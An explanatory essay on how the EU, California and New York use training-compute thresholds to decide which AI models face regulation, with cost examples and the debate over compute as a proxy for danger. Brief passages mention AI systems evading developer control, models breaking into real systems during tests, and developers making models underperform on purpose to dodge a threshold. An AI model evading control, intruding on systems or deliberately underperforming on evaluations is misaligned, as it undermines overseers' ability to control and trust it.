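Lawmakers also treat labs' inputs as evidence of what is at stake. The main laws on advanced AI in Europe, California and New York define which models they cover by how much computing was used to train them, and some add a test based on cost or revenue.

Danger would be a better legal test than training compute, but nobody can measure it before a model exists. Tests of a model's abilities have to wait until training is well under way, and experts disagree about how to turn the results into a level of risk. Training compute can be estimated much earlier, because developers have to reserve chips in advance and so know roughly how much computing a run will take. It also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines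 on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give similar reasons for relying on training compute, but call it an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so even the first rule of this kind treated the same amount of computing as more dangerous in some models than in others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ figure remains in state laws.

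### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

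Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. They can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but they have to prove it, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In Europe, compute therefore sets only the starting assumption, which the Commission can override based on a model's capabilities.

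The guidelines, which are not legally binding, also explain what to count:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Exploratory research that only taught the staff something |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses | Training a larger model whose answers the new model learns from |

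A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computing used for all 100, but if the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, it counts none. The distinction makes sense in principle, since only the first batch improved the model, but an inspector would need good records to tell the two cases apart.

Developers' estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

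### From training cost to revenue

California's legislature first passed a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and required their developers to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

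A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but mostly requires disclosure. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold, even if the model is never released. These "frontier developers" must publish a basic report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model evading its developer's control.

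The revenue test is meant to spare smaller companies, and its level was partly a political compromise. A California Assembly committee analysis lists raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Compute cost covered only the final training run, priced at the average published rates of American cloud providers when training began. A developer had to calculate this cost itself, and took on the law's duties once it had spent more than $100 million training frontier models.

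That cost test would have been hard to apply consistently. By the method described earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization. In the faster 8-bit format, at $1.50 per chip-hour, it costs about $79 million. The law would have covered the first run and exempted the second, although both use the same number of operations. The test would also have become looser over time. If rental prices fell as fast as chips' performance per dollar has been rising, about 49% a year, the $160 million run would cost less than $100 million after about 14 months.

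Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 removed the cost test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds as California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

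Revenue is easier to check than training cost because accountants already measure it. But it measures sales, which can have little to do with a company's research. Both states add in the revenue of affiliated companies, so Meta's AI lab counts as large because of Meta's advertising business. A startup with $10 billion from investors and no customers doesn't count as large, even if it uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. At $2 per chip-hour, that training run would cost about $190 million, enough to put the startup under all the duties in New York's original version.

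### One model under five rules

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in annual revenue does the following work to build a model. All costs are calculated at $160 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, although reinforcement learning and experiments use chips less efficiently and so would cost more.

| Work | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁵ | $96 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁵ | $32 million |
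| Generating private synthetic data | 3 × 10²⁵ | $48 million |
| Many small experiments | 4 × 10²⁶ | $640 million |

The final run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $128 million. The whole project took more than six times as much of both. The rules treat the model as follows:

| Rule | FLOP counted | Threshold | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | Yes, by presumption |
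| California SB 53 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | 8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Only if distilled from a frontier model |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ and $100 million | No |

The model clearly exceeds the European threshold, because the final run alone is eight times that amount. Whether it meets the threshold in the two enacted state laws is less certain. Under both laws, the count "shall include" the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but neither mentions synthetic data. If a court included it, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the developer would face all the duties of a large frontier developer. So $48 million of computing, about 6% of the project's cost, could determine whether the state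 laws apply to this model.

New York's first version had a rule for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. It covered a distilled model whose final run cost more than $5 million if the larger model was a frontier model and the two had similar capabilities. If the developer's synthetic data came from such a model, the rule would have applied here. The amended law has no such rule. The larger model would still make its owner a frontier developer in both states, but releasing the smaller one would not trigger the reporting duties that come with releasing a frontier model.

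The experiments account for 78% of the project's cost, but none of the five rules counts them. The 78% figure is invented, though final training runs took only a minority of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu point out that people discussing compute thresholds often mean only the final training run.

### The argument over compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is the most suitable first filter available because it correlates with capability and risk, can be calculated before training, and can be verified by outsiders. They also call it an imperfect proxy. They think crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and that the results should determine which safety measures a developer needs.

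Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often overtake larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released a year earlier and had more than 20 times as many parameters. The Llama model took about a fifth as much training compute, by the usual formula. Hooker suggests adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

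Supporters and critics of compute thresholds agree that compute doesn't measure danger. They disagree about whether so many dangerous models will fall below the threshold that it will be misleading even as a first filter, and about whether regulators have anything better.

A fixed threshold can err in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross it, including some well behind the frontier. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same capability, so a dangerous model can stay below the threshold. If the necessary compute fell to a third each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, barely above the European threshold and far below the American ones.

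### GPT-5 and other tests

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made extra post-training so productive that a lab could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that took $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that took $200 million and $2 million. At $160 million per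 10²⁶ FLOP, the more expensive model would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold, and the cheaper one about 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is far below it.

These numbers are rough, and the tenfold saving depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for either GPT model, so its estimate does not show whether GPT-5 exceeded 10²⁶.

The total computing behind GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Under a law that counted only final training runs, OpenAI's effort would have appeared to shrink while it was growing. This supports Hooker's argument about individual models, but it is a weaker objection to using compute to identify the developers worth watching. OpenAI was spending so much on computing that any reasonable measure of its total effort would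 have identified it.

GPT-5 may also be an exception. OpenAI was short of time and didn't yet know how to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It expected post-training to become a large part of total compute soon, after which further progress would again require bigger runs. California, New York and the EU all count reinforcement learning, so that growth would count toward their thresholds.

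DeepSeek-V4 is a harder case for defenders of thresholds. Its pre-training compute, estimated earlier at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one, yet DeepSeek placed the model only about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Post-training and private synthetic data would push it over the European threshold if they added about 3%, but it would still be far below California's. If a frontier model can do something dangerous, a model like V4 may be able to do it a few months later without coming near 10²⁶ FLOP.

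These thresholds also don't count the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, though a developer can get better answers by letting it work longer on each one. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among four techniques, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing one. *Beyond Training* still describes thresholds as a useful first screen at the training stage.

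Heim and Koessler claim that outsiders can verify compute, but so far this has been true only in principle. Cloud providers know how many chips they rent to a lab and for how long, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Public estimates are a poor substitute. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, spans almost the entire gap between the European and American thresholds.

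### Keeping a threshold current

The European threshold dates from 2023 and is now low compared with the largest training runs, since Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments.

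The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for this to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold. Raising it would mean fewer notifications from developers far behind the frontier, but would also more clearly exclude models like DeepSeek-V4 unless the Commission designated them individually.

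California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the law. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

A threshold based on performance would adjust by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, which would include DeepSeek-V4 if its developer's assessment is right. But a developer can't be sure whether its model qualifies until it has trained it, and could be tempted to make it score badly on purpose. Total R&D compute would be a better guide to a developer's effort than the compute used in the final training run, and would have moved in the right direction for GPT-5. Companies rarely publish it,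 though, and even Anthropic's prospectus combines the costs of research and serving customers.

### Who gets examined, and how dangerous the model is

Compute thresholds are good enough for deciding which developers regulators should look at first. Anthropic, whose models broke into real systems during tests, spent $9.9 billion on computing in a single quarter, so a regulator didn't need a precise measure of risk to know that the company deserved attention. A threshold will miss some capable followers, but this matters less if regulators can add them by name, as the Commission can.

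A regulator can't judge how dangerous a particular model is from the amount of computing used to train it. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP isn't twice as dangerous as one that took 10²⁶. The same model, trained with the same compute, is more dangerous if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards than if its developer monitors every use. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do, which is a better measure of danger than compute, but each company sets and applies its own test.

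Under the European guidelines, a developer can't avoid the systemic-risk class by promising safeguards, however good they are. It can use safeguards only to meet the duties that follow, when it has to assess what the model could do and how well the safeguards work.
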